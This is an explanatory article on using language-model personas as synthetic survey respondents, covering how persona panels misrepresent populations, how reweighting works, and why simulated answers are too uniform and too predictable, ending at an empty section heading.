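# Synthetic Personas and Generated Reactions as Misleading Consumer-Opinion Data

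## What synthetic consumer data is and what it must match

Synthetic consumer data consists of survey answers, product ratings and comments that a large language model writes in the role of a consumer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A synthetic respondent is a model that answers as if it were a particular person or kind of person, and a persona is the description of that person in the model's instructions. Silicon sampling means producing a whole survey sample from synthetic respondents instead of people. The method is fast and cheap, but its value as evidence depends on how closely the output matches the answers real customers would have given.

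### How a simulated survey works

Suppose a firm wants to know how shoppers will rate a new toothpaste and, instead of recruiting shoppers, asks 1,000 simulated ones. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The firm describes the population it cares about, say American adults who buy their own toothpaste, by age, sex, income and region.
2. It writes 1,000 personas to fit that description. One might be a 52-year-old man in Tucson who rents and earns $45,000. The traits can come from census tables or real survey records, or a model can make them up, which skews the panel in ways of its own.
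3. For each persona it sends the model a prompt containing the persona, a description or picture of the toothpaste, and a question about buying it.
4. The model returns a rating or a short comment. It picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the likeliest words.
5. If the answers are comments, software converts them to numbers.
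6. An analyst adds up the numbers and reports, for instance, that 62% of shoppers would probably or definitely buy.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, followed nearly this path with real product ideas. The team, from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated personal care concepts from 1 to 5 for purchase intent, meaning how likely they were to buy. For each respondent, the researchers gave a model the person's age, gender and, where available, income and other traits, then showed it the same concept slide and asked the same question. One generated comment read, "Sounds expensive, and I'm not sure I buy all that 'microbiome' talk." The human comments were mostly less detailed, along the lines of "It's good". A reader who judged by detail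 would take the generated comments for the better customer feedback, so detail is poor evidence that a comment came from a customer.

Some vendors use much more detailed personas. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a digital twin as a language model combined with rich information about one person so that the model mimics that person's behaviour. The persona is only one of the analyst's choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on the scale. The toothpaste firm's 62% came from one combination of these choices.

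### What a survey of people does differently

A human survey collects answers from real people. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling describes a strict version, in which Pew, an American research organisation, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them. Nobody can volunteer. Random selection lets a statistician generalise from the people who answered to the people nobody asked. Many commercial panels let people sign themselves up, but their answers still come from people the researcher doesn't control and can differ from what the researcher expected.

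*Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) tested whether simulation can do the same. A survey of 420 Silicon Valley developers had produced some counterintuitive results: 74% felt compelled to carry out directives that clashed with their values, and self-described centrists were the least concerned about ethics. The researchers then had five leading AI systems generate responses to the same survey. The responses were plausible, but none of the systems reproduced the counterintuitive results, and they deviated from the real data in such similar ways that the real data looked like the outlier. This is a single survey, chosen partly because few of its questions had been asked in public before. Opinions about toothpaste should be easier to simulate. Maier and colleagues suspect that their own method works for oral care because people discuss it so much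 in forums and reviews, and therefore in the training text.

There is a more basic disagreement about what a survey is. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. If the aim is prediction, Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, sees nothing wrong with modelling, and no rule that one must talk to people. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research* takes the forecasting side outright: it calls market research essentially a prediction problem, and the economist John Horton recommends simulating decisions before making them. Chris Chapman, a former researcher at Google and Microsoft, rejects the premise. In Sawtooth Software's *Why Synthetic Survey Data Isn't Real Data* he argues that people do not carry a fixed liking for a brand around with them; they construct an answer when someone asks. (Sawtooth sells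 survey software.)

Chapman's point seems right about surveys, but one can still try to forecast what people will construct. It does mean that the 62% the firm bought is a forecast of what a survey would find. Trust in such a forecast should depend on how well earlier ones matched real outcomes on similar questions.

### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error is the difference between a sample and its population that comes from chance in who is selected. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). When *p* is one half, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people and about half that for 4,000. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for 5,119 randomly recruited adults.

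Bias is error that pushes in the same direction however many answers come in. Human surveys have it too. Counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out, the cumulative response rate for that survey was 3%, and if the missing 97% think differently in ways that weighting cannot repair, a larger sample will not help. The two kinds of error combine as

typical error² = bias² + standard error²

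where the standard error is the margin divided by 1.96. With a bias of 6 points, 1,000 respondents give a typical error of about 6.2 points, and 100,000 respondents give 6.0.

This matters more for simulation than for fieldwork because extra synthetic respondents cost almost nothing. Morris, Leff and Enns raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, and the error went from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had all come from sampling, it would have dropped to about 2.2 points. Their report comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of humans, but the result is what one would expect if most of the error is bias.

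Chapman argues that a margin of error on 1,000 synthetic respondents describes nothing, because model outputs are not a random sample from any definable population. He also calls the outputs deterministic, which is an overstatement, since models ordinarily sample their words at random. A fairer reading is that the margin shows how precisely the run estimates the model's own average answer. Steffen Jahn and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside it. *Consistently Wrong*, a research blog's summary of the study (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the synthetic samples became better at reproducing their own results than at reproducing people's.

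### The opinion distribution, and how to measure a mismatch

A firm needs to know the opinion distribution, which is the share of a population that gives each possible answer. For a five-point question, the distribution is five percentages that add up to 100%. An average hides most of this information. Here are two invented panels rating the toothpaste.

| Purchase intent | Human panel | Simulated panel |
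|---|---|---|
| 1 (definitely not) | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 (definitely yes) | 40% | 5% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The averages are identical, but in the human panel two in five shoppers are set on buying the product and one in five would refuse to buy it, while in the simulated panel nobody minds it. A firm would price and advertise the product differently depending on which result it had, and might drop it in one case but not the other.

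Researchers use several measures to compare synthetic answers with human ones, and they pick up different faults.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. In the table the gaps are 20, 5, 35, 25 and 35 points, so the mean absolute error is 24 points. It would be zero if calculated from the two averages alone, so the result depends on which figures the researcher uses.

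Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so calculating it requires several products. If people give three toothpastes average ratings of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2, and a model gives them 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every model rating is one point too low.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares running totals. In the human panel, 60% of answers are a rating of 4 or lower, compared with 95% in the simulated panel. That 35-point gap is the largest on the scale, so the distance is 0.35. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means they don't overlap. Some papers report one minus the distance and call it similarity.

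The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps between the running totals instead of taking the largest. Here the gaps are 20, 25, 10 and 35 percentage points, which add up to 90 percentage points, or 0.9. Turning one set of bars into the other therefore requires moving answers by an average of at least 0.9 rating points.

Maier and colleagues' results show that these measures can diverge widely. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer with only a digit, it mostly returned 3. Its average across products was 2.96, against 4.0 for people, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov similarity was only 0.26. Yet its product averages still correlated with the human ones at 0.66, about 80% of what the researchers estimated a repeat survey of new people would achieve. They found the reverse with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when they left demographic details out of the prompt and converted written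 comments into ratings. Similarity rose to 0.91, but the correlation fell to about half of the repeat-survey estimate, so the ratings were distributed much like people's but did little to separate good products from bad ones.

Correlation is the measure to use for choosing among five concepts, but it is close to useless for estimating how many people will buy. A claim that synthetic data is "90% accurate" means little unless you know which measure it refers to.

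### Where the idea comes from

The term silicon sampling comes from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, a 2022 preprint published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each survey participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other traits. They then recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for..." with the Republican or the Democratic candidate.

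GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, compared with the 40.4% reported by the survey's respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended. Correlations between the simulated votes and those of the matching respondents were high, at 0.90 to 0.94, but the backstories included party and ideology, which together strongly predict an American's vote. Among pure independents in 2020, the correlation was 0.02, and the simulated and real votes agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

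The reasoning behind the method fits in one line. Write *V* for an answer and *B* for a backstory:

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*), summed over all backstories.

A model's training text does not contain people in the right proportions, so Argyle and colleagues took P(*B*), the mix of people, from a real survey. The model alone supplies P(*V* | *B*), the spread of answers among people who share a backstory. They called the property this requires algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human subgroups. They wanted researchers to establish it separately for each topic and group, and they did not claim that a model could simulate a specific individual.

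Suchecki and Florès (2026) explain in *Answering the persona, not the person* that a synthetic respondent must behave like a random draw from all the people who fit the persona. For example, simulated 52-year-old renters in Tucson should disagree about toothpaste roughly as much as real ones do. This requirement is still not easy to meet with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of running the method on GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

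### Who uses it now

Argyle and colleagues suggested testing question wordings and analysis plans on a model before paying for fieldwork, and pretesting remains one of the main research uses. Chapman objects even to this, arguing that random answers will exercise every branch of a questionnaire without adding bias. That is true for checking that the survey software works, but a model might sometimes reveal that a question is confusing, which random answers will not do.

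Companies use synthetic consumer data for much more than pretesting. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026), a vendor's brochure, advertises digital twins for product and market validation, campaign intelligence, and measurement and forecasting. Esomar, the market research industry's association, has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data. *Synthetic data vs. human insights* (Hundrev, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Qualtrics in which 69% of researchers had used synthetic responses in the past year. This figure is second-hand and does not distinguish researchers who tried synthetic responses once from those who rely on them routinely.

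Political campaigns have started using simulated focus groups. In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab said he would allow them for internal brainstorming about a message, but not for learning how voters make sense of politics or for deciding something as weighty as whether to enter an alliance. Smith (2026) offers evidence for some caution, reporting in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate the public mood poorly.

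### Disclosed simulation, undisclosed simulation and invention

Three quite different things could be behind the claim that 62% of shoppers would buy the toothpaste, and people often call all of them "fake data".

In a disclosed simulation, the firm says that the 62% comes from 1,000 synthetic respondents, and ideally names the model and publishes the prompts. The number may still be badly wrong, but readers know it was simulated, and a sceptic can rerun the procedure or ask real shoppers the same question.

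In an undisclosed simulation, the firm does the same work and gets the same number, but the slide reads "62% of shoppers". This is passing off, which means presenting generated opinions as those of real people, by statement or by omission. A phrase like "insights from 1,000 consumers" is enough to count. It is still passing off even if the number turns out to be accurate, because readers believe that shoppers gave answers and weigh the figure accordingly.

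In outright invention, nobody ran a survey. Somebody made up the 62% or the quotations beside it. Asking a chatbot to write five delighted customer reviews is also invention, because the person asking chose the opinion in advance. An invented number has no method to compare with others, so the only useful check is to ask for the underlying records.

Pew Research Center distinguishes silicon sampling, which a company chooses to use, from fraud in which people use AI to fill in paid online surveys at scale. A firm deceived by this fraud has paid for human answers and may report the AI-generated ones as human in good faith.

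## How generated personas misrepresent a population

A simulated survey can go wrong before the model answers any questions, because the personas may not match the population the firm wants to study. Argyle et al. and Maier et al. avoided much of this problem by giving each persona the traits of a different real survey respondent. If the toothpaste firm has no such records, it can build personas from published statistics, have a model write them, or download a ready-made set, but any of these methods can produce the wrong mix of people.

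### Marginal and joint distributions

A marginal distribution gives the share of a population in each category of one trait, such as age. A joint distribution gives the share in each combination of traits, such as people under 30 who earn over $100,000. Statistical offices publish many marginal distributions but fewer joint ones, and they could never publish every joint distribution because ten traits with five categories each make almost ten million combinations.

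Suppose the firm knows that 20% of its shoppers are under 30, 60% are between 30 and 64, and 20% are older. It also knows that 25% earn $100,000 or more, but not how many of these high earners are in each age group. The easy method is to draw each persona's age and income separately, so about 5% of personas (20% × 25%) will be under 30 and earn $100,000 or more. The following invented numbers show how 1,000 such personas might compare with 1,000 real shoppers.

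| Age | Real, under $100,000 | Real, $100,000 or more | Personas, under $100,000 | Personas, $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 190 | 10 | 150 | 50 |
| 30–64 | 400 | 200 | 450 | 150 |
| 65 and over | 160 | 40 | 150 | 50 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 750 | 250 |

The panel has five times as many well-paid young people as it should, even though its totals for age and for income are each correct. If they are the only people who would buy the toothpaste at $15, the panel shows 5% of shoppers buying it, when the true figure is 1%. An analyst who checked age and income separately would not find the error.

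When personas are given more traits, the method also produces people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old widower with a doctorate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. A firm can filter out these absurd cases, but errors involving plausible personas are harder to catch. A 27-year-old earning $120,000 looks fine individually, and the error is in how many of them the method generates.

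### A ready-made panel checked against official statistics

In April 2026, the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a free dataset of one million invented Korean adults. Each record combines demographic traits with several short descriptions of the person's life. In *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, a catalogue page for an extended edition, NVIDIA says it based the personas on Korea's real demographic, geographic and personality distributions.

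Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared NVIDIA's persona dataset with official figures. The totals matched closely, with the split between men and women off by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the provinces' shares off by 0.06 points on average. But several combinations of traits matched poorly. NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, without interactions.

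| | Official figure | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Women among machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Women among clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 83.0% | 40.2% |
| Young men on active military duty | 26–29% | 1.1% |

A firm that used these personas to plan a line of women's workwear would overestimate women's share of machine operators threefold. The error is larger for construction labourers in the American edition, where about half are women, compared with about 4% in US census data.

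Some of the comparisons are rough. The official graduate figure covers people who had recently left four-year universities, though restricting the personas to university graduates aged 23 to 26 widened the gap. The military figure is Bae's own estimate for ages 19 to 22, while the persona figure runs to age 25, which must explain part of the difference. But Korea drafts men when they are young, so the difference in age ranges can't explain why personas in their early thirties are more likely to be on active duty than those aged 19 to 25.

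Bae also measured the association between sex and occupation using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.36 in the official data and 0.21 among the personas, so the dataset kept 58% of the real association. That percentage depends somewhat on how the personas' free-text job titles are sorted into official categories. A partly manual sorting raised it to between 71% and 73%, so the association was still weaker than in the official data.

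Other combinations of traits were realistic. The personas' first names fit their years of birth, and marital status by sex was within three points of the official figures. The combinations in the dataset are therefore not all random, but a buyer can't tell from the totals which ones are sound.

### What happens when a model adds the detail

Age, sex and income make for a thin persona, and it is tempting to have a model fill in the rest. Li and colleagues tested what this does to the results. They sorted the common methods into four tiers, according to how much of the persona a model writes:

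- **Meta personas** contain only age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from a joint distribution published by the US Census Bureau. The model writes nothing.
- **Objective tabular personas** add facts such as education, occupation and income. The model chooses most of these from fixed lists based on census categories.
- **Subjective tabular personas** also include politics, religion, personality scores, quirks and leisure habits, many of them in the model's own words.
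- **Descriptive personas** are free-form portraits that the model writes from the meta persona. According to Li and colleagues, this is the most common approach to large-scale persona generation in industry.

The researchers drew 1,000 meta personas per state and had six open-source models add detail to them, which produced about one million personas. They asked the panels more than 500 multiple-choice questions. All the tiers started from the same census data, so any difference in results between them should come from what the models added.

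The 2024 US presidential election was the clearest test because its result was known. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and chose their votes, the personas with only census data came closest to the real outcome. The simulated vote shifted left as the model added more detail, and with the most detailed personas, every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, even though those results were presumably in the models' training data.

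A left lean in the model casting the votes would not explain why the same model did better with the bare personas. Li and colleagues also had each model vote on behalf of personas written by the other models, and they found the bias across models. Instructions to be neutral made no substantial difference. However, one model outside the main six, Yi-34B, leaned substantially to the right.

Part of the drift probably occurs because the model assigns each persona an ideology and a party in the subjective tier, and nothing in the instructions ties the number of Democrats to the real electorate. A panel with too many Democrats misrepresents the electorate regardless of how its personas vote. A consumer panel has the same weakness if the model determines how many shoppers are vegetarian or short of money.

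Li and colleagues also wrote 20 questions on consumer choices, entertainment, education, technology and climate. As the personas grew more detailed, they became more likely to prefer a more expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper, less green one, to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*, and to rate liberal arts degrees above science and engineering ones.

These results show drift, but the researchers could not measure error because they had no human answers to the same questions. The detailed personas may have been closer to real car buyers than the bare ones were. The drift is still a problem for a carmaker, because its estimate of demand for the greener car would depend on how much biography it had asked the model to write.

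Another 500 questions had human answers from Pew surveys, collected in a dataset called OpinionQA. The choice of tier mattered more for some topics than for others, and Li and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably reproduced the opinions of a society.

### What models put into a biography

To see where the drift came from, Li and colleagues ran the personas through software that scores text for sentiment and subjectivity. Both scores rose as the models wrote more. The free-form descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community", while words for hardship or bad experiences were absent. A panel of proud, settled people with close families might well care less about the price of a car than real buyers do. This explanation is plausible but only inferred from the texts. Researchers could test it directly by rewriting the same biographies in a flatter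 tone and checking whether the votes and purchases moved back.

Generated personas also describe themselves more cheerfully than real people do. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people from a range of US racial groups six open questions about their lives. They then had three models answer as personas with the same demographics, at four levels of detail, for a total of 1,512 personas. The models' answers were more positive than the participants' for every racial group. On a scale from −1 to 1, answers averaged 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants.

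The text the models generated for Hispanic personas also mentioned "heritage", "roots" and "abuela" (grandmother), while the real people mostly wrote about work, family and what they wanted to do. This happened even when the prompt included the persona's occupation and relationship status. A food company that tested a new salsa on such personas would get reactions from characters defined mostly by their ethnicity.

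Models also have defaults for traits that the prompt leaves out. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires with no demographic information and asked them to imagine the person behind each. The models had to supply age, gender, race, politics and so on. The five models produced very different populations from the same questionnaires.

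| Model | Women | White | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 43% |

The generated personas had an average age of 28 to 32 and lived mostly in big American cities. None were Muslim or Jewish. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same shares, so the skew was not due to chance.

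The percentages show what a firm gets by default if it asks for "1,000 realistic consumers" and leaves the traits to the model. They are not errors against a known target, because nobody had told the models which country to represent, and the questionnaires were themselves simulated from the demographics of a group of mostly female 19-year-olds. The models in this experiment and in the comparison with self-descriptions date from 2024, and newer ones may have different defaults.

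Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 3% to 99% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 94% with GPT-4o. The researchers know of no studies linking psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn of harmful stereotyping. A model writing personas freely can add associations that don't exist in the population, whereas drawing traits separately weakens real ones.

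Adding detail to personas may not make their answers accurate enough to justify these risks, even when the detail is true. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a test by Peng and colleagues in which personas built from real people's records predicted those people's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for demographics alone.

### Diagnosing and reweighting a panel

A firm can check the demographics of a persona panel in much the same way as a pollster checks a sample. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, did this for the Korean Nemotron set, dividing it into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. Their measure was the total variation distance:

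distance = ½ × Σ |persona share − official share|, summed over all cells.

In the invented table of ages and incomes above, the gaps add up to 200 people in 1,000, or 0.20, so the distance is half that, 0.10. No group formed from those cells is therefore over- or underrepresented by more than 10 percentage points.

The Nemotron set's distance from the population register for April 2026 was 0.0181, or at most 1.81 percentage points, compared with 0.0056 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The population had aged while the dataset stayed the same. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of both the personas and the adults registered in January 2025, but 16.3% of registered adults by April 2026. Official sources also differ on whether to count foreign residents and citizens living abroad. A vendor's statement that its personas "match the census" is therefore incomplete without a date and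 a definition of the population, and the buyer should repeat the check against current figures.

This good result is consistent with Bae's poor one, because Song and Hong examined sex, age and province, while the worst mismatches Bae found were in occupation and military service.

If the shares in the panel don't match those in the population, the firm can use one of two standard methods to reweight the panel so that some personas count more than others.

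Cell poststratification weights each persona by its cell's official share divided by that cell's share of the personas. In the invented table, a well-paid persona under 30 would get a weight of 10/50 = 0.2, and a well-paid one between 30 and 64 would get 200/150 = 1.33. The weighted personas then match the official joint distribution exactly. However, the firm must know that distribution, and every cell must contain at least one persona, since an empty cell has nothing to weight.

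Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. Raking would not change the weights in the invented panel, because the panel's age and income totals are already right.

On the Nemotron data, Song and Hong found that raking cut the distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073, and that cell poststratification cut it to zero by construction. None of the weights was extreme. But when they split the data by single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty. Reweighting by sex, age and province also leaves occupation, education and the written life stories uncorrected, so a firm that wants results for female machine operators has to check that combination separately.

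### What reweighting cannot correct

Song and Hong describe correct demographics as necessary but not sufficient for valid answers. Perfect weights correct only P(*B*), the mix of people in Argyle and colleagues' formula, which leaves

error = Σ P(*B*) × (simulated share in group *B* − real share in group *B*).

Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of shoppers, and 60% of simulated shoppers that age would buy a toothpaste, compared with 35% of real ones. That difference alone raises the overall result by 5 percentage points, even if the firm weights the panel carefully.

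Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean K-EXAONE, answer yes-or-no questions as about 8,000 Nemotron personas. The questions covered the use of services such as video streaming and generative AI. Kim and Cho weighted the answers to match the sex and age mix of a large national survey, but the average error against that survey was still 14 to 19 points across two survey years.

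The survey's sampling error was far too small to explain the gap. Some of it could come from traits that the weights ignored, such as occupation, but much of it looks like stereotyping by age. Gemini's personas in their sixties understated their age group's use of video streaming by 64 points. Answers within a group can also be too similar even when their average is right. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared personas with about 268,000 Amazon users and found that the personas had less diverse preferences.

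Bae recommends the Nemotron personas for testing software and prompts, where the mix of people hardly matters, and advises against using them to estimate what Koreans do or think.

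## Why simulated answers are too uniform and too predictable

Even if the toothpaste firm's panel of personas has exactly the right mix of people, the answers can still go wrong in two ways that don't show up in an average. Variance compression means synthetic answers differ from one another less than real people's answers do. Over-determination means a persona's traits predict its answers better than real people's traits predict theirs. The two faults often occur together, but a model can have one without the other.

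### How a model picks an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If the firm asks for a rating from 1 to 5, the probabilities for one persona might be 10% for a 3, 70% for a 4 and 20% for a 5.

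Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Temperature | Rating of 3 | Rating of 4 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 52% | 28% |

Silicon sampling assumes that at some setting the spread of a model's answers matches the spread among real people who fit the persona. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that it usually doesn't come close. They told GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the output but never produced the mixture. Asked for a random whole number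 from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas and asked it Pew survey questions, repeating each combination of persona and question 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical.

A higher temperature can't fix this when the scores are far apart. On some tasks, the top two scores differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 makes the favoured answer e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the runner-up. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the ratio is still about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

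### The likeliest answer is not a random person

Suppose 60% of 52-year-old renters would buy the toothpaste. "Would buy" is then the best single guess about any one of them, but if the model gives that answer for every such persona, the panel shows all of them buying.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a short proof that guessing this way maximises accuracy. Let *pᵢ* be the share of people who hold opinion *i*, and *qᵢ* the probability that the model gives it. The chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen person's is

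Σ *pᵢqᵢ* ≤ *p*₁,

where *p*₁ is the share holding the commonest opinion. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the commonest opinion. Among the renters, that strategy matches 60% of the time, while a model that reproduced the real 60/40 split would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

The researchers also tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a 2020 survey question about unauthorised immigrants. A model that perfectly reproduced the spread of real opinions would have matched individual respondents 45% of the time, and always giving the most common answer would have matched 59% of the time. All four models scored about 55%. They could exceed 45% only by giving popular answers too often, so a high accuracy score can be a sign that simulated answers are too uniform.

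### What causes the concentration

Li, Li and Qiu suggest that training for accuracy is the cause. Their proof assumes that training rewards exact matches, but initial training instead penalises the model by −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, and a model that put 100% on "would buy" would incur an infinite penalty the first time the text continued differently. Initial training should therefore roughly preserve the 60/40 split. The explanation fits better with the later stages, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

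The best evidence also points to those later stages. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models before and after tuning, measuring the total variation distance between the distribution they requested and the one they got. The distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. It also rose at each stage of OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage. Extra training that contained no instructions, mostly on computer code, did not increase the distance for Qwen. The researchers also applied fractions of the tuning to the model's weights while keeping the prompt fixed, and the distance rose as the fraction increased.

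These results come close to showing that instruction tuning causes much of the collapse, though the tasks were artificial and the models were small. The untuned models weren't good samplers either, and all of them failed when the target distribution had five options with uneven shares.

It is less clear which part of the tuning matters. One popular candidate is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as human raters' systematic preference for familiar text. If raters mark down unusual answers, training on their preferences will make those answers rarer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists this as one of several proposed causes. It can't be the only one, because Mistral's developers say they tuned their model on example answers without training on human feedback, and its answers also became less varied.

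*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which tuning on example answers preserved diversity and preference training then reduced it. Jang and colleagues found losses at both stages. The results may be compatible, because Liu measured how many different meanings a model's answers had, while Jang's team measured how well answers matched set percentages.

The third possible explanation is stereotyped source text. If most writing about young city-dwellers shows them caring about the environment, a model may give that view to nearly every persona of the type. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, favour a similar explanation, but their only evidence is that the outputs look stereotyped. Researchers can sometimes trace a pattern to its source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one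 model's recurring "Elias" and lighthouse stories to 3,053 documents in its tuning data. Similar work on consumer opinions would test this explanation.

### How the average hides two different markets

The law of total variance separates the two faults. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for any division of a population into segments,

total variance = average variance within segments + variance of the segment means.

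Suppose the firm's shoppers fall into two equal segments, parents and non-parents, who rate the toothpaste from 1 to 5, and that non-parents give lower ratings.

| | Real shoppers | Synthetic shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Segment means | 3.5 and 4.1 | 3.3 and 4.3 |
| Overall mean | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation within each segment | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Variance within segments | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the segment means | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
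| Total variance | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| Share the segment explains | 8% | 61% |

Checking the overall mean would not reveal a problem. But the total variance is almost two thirds lower (variance compression), and the segment explains 61% of the variance instead of 8% (over-determination). If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen non-parent likes the toothpaste more than a randomly chosen parent does about a third of the time in the real market, but only about 4% of the time in the synthetic one. A marketer relying on the synthetic data would see two sharply different markets and might pay for two advertising campaigns when one would do.

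Most of the rise comes from synthetic answers varying less within each segment. The segment would explain 36% of the variance with the real means and the synthetic standard deviation, compared with 20% with the synthetic means and the real standard deviation.

Political scientists found this problem in 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. They gave it the traits of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and had it rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times per participant. The averages looked good and the order of the groups was mostly right, but the ratings varied too little. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other one had a standard deviation of 16.1 among synthetic respondents and 31.4 among real ones. The synthetic gap had also grown more since 2012. Someone planning a survey from the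 synthetic data would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough to detect that growth, when nearly ten times as many were needed based on the real data.

The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how each trait relates to the ratings when the other traits are held constant. Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign. In a product survey, a reversed sign could mean reporting that older buyers like something more than younger buyers do when they like it less.

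Leaving politics out of the persona prompt greatly increased the errors for political parties and other politically charged groups, but barely changed them for most racial and religious groups. The researchers also ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023, and by July the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. OpenAI had updated the model in late June, but outsiders could not tell what in the update caused the change.

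### Over-determination in newer models

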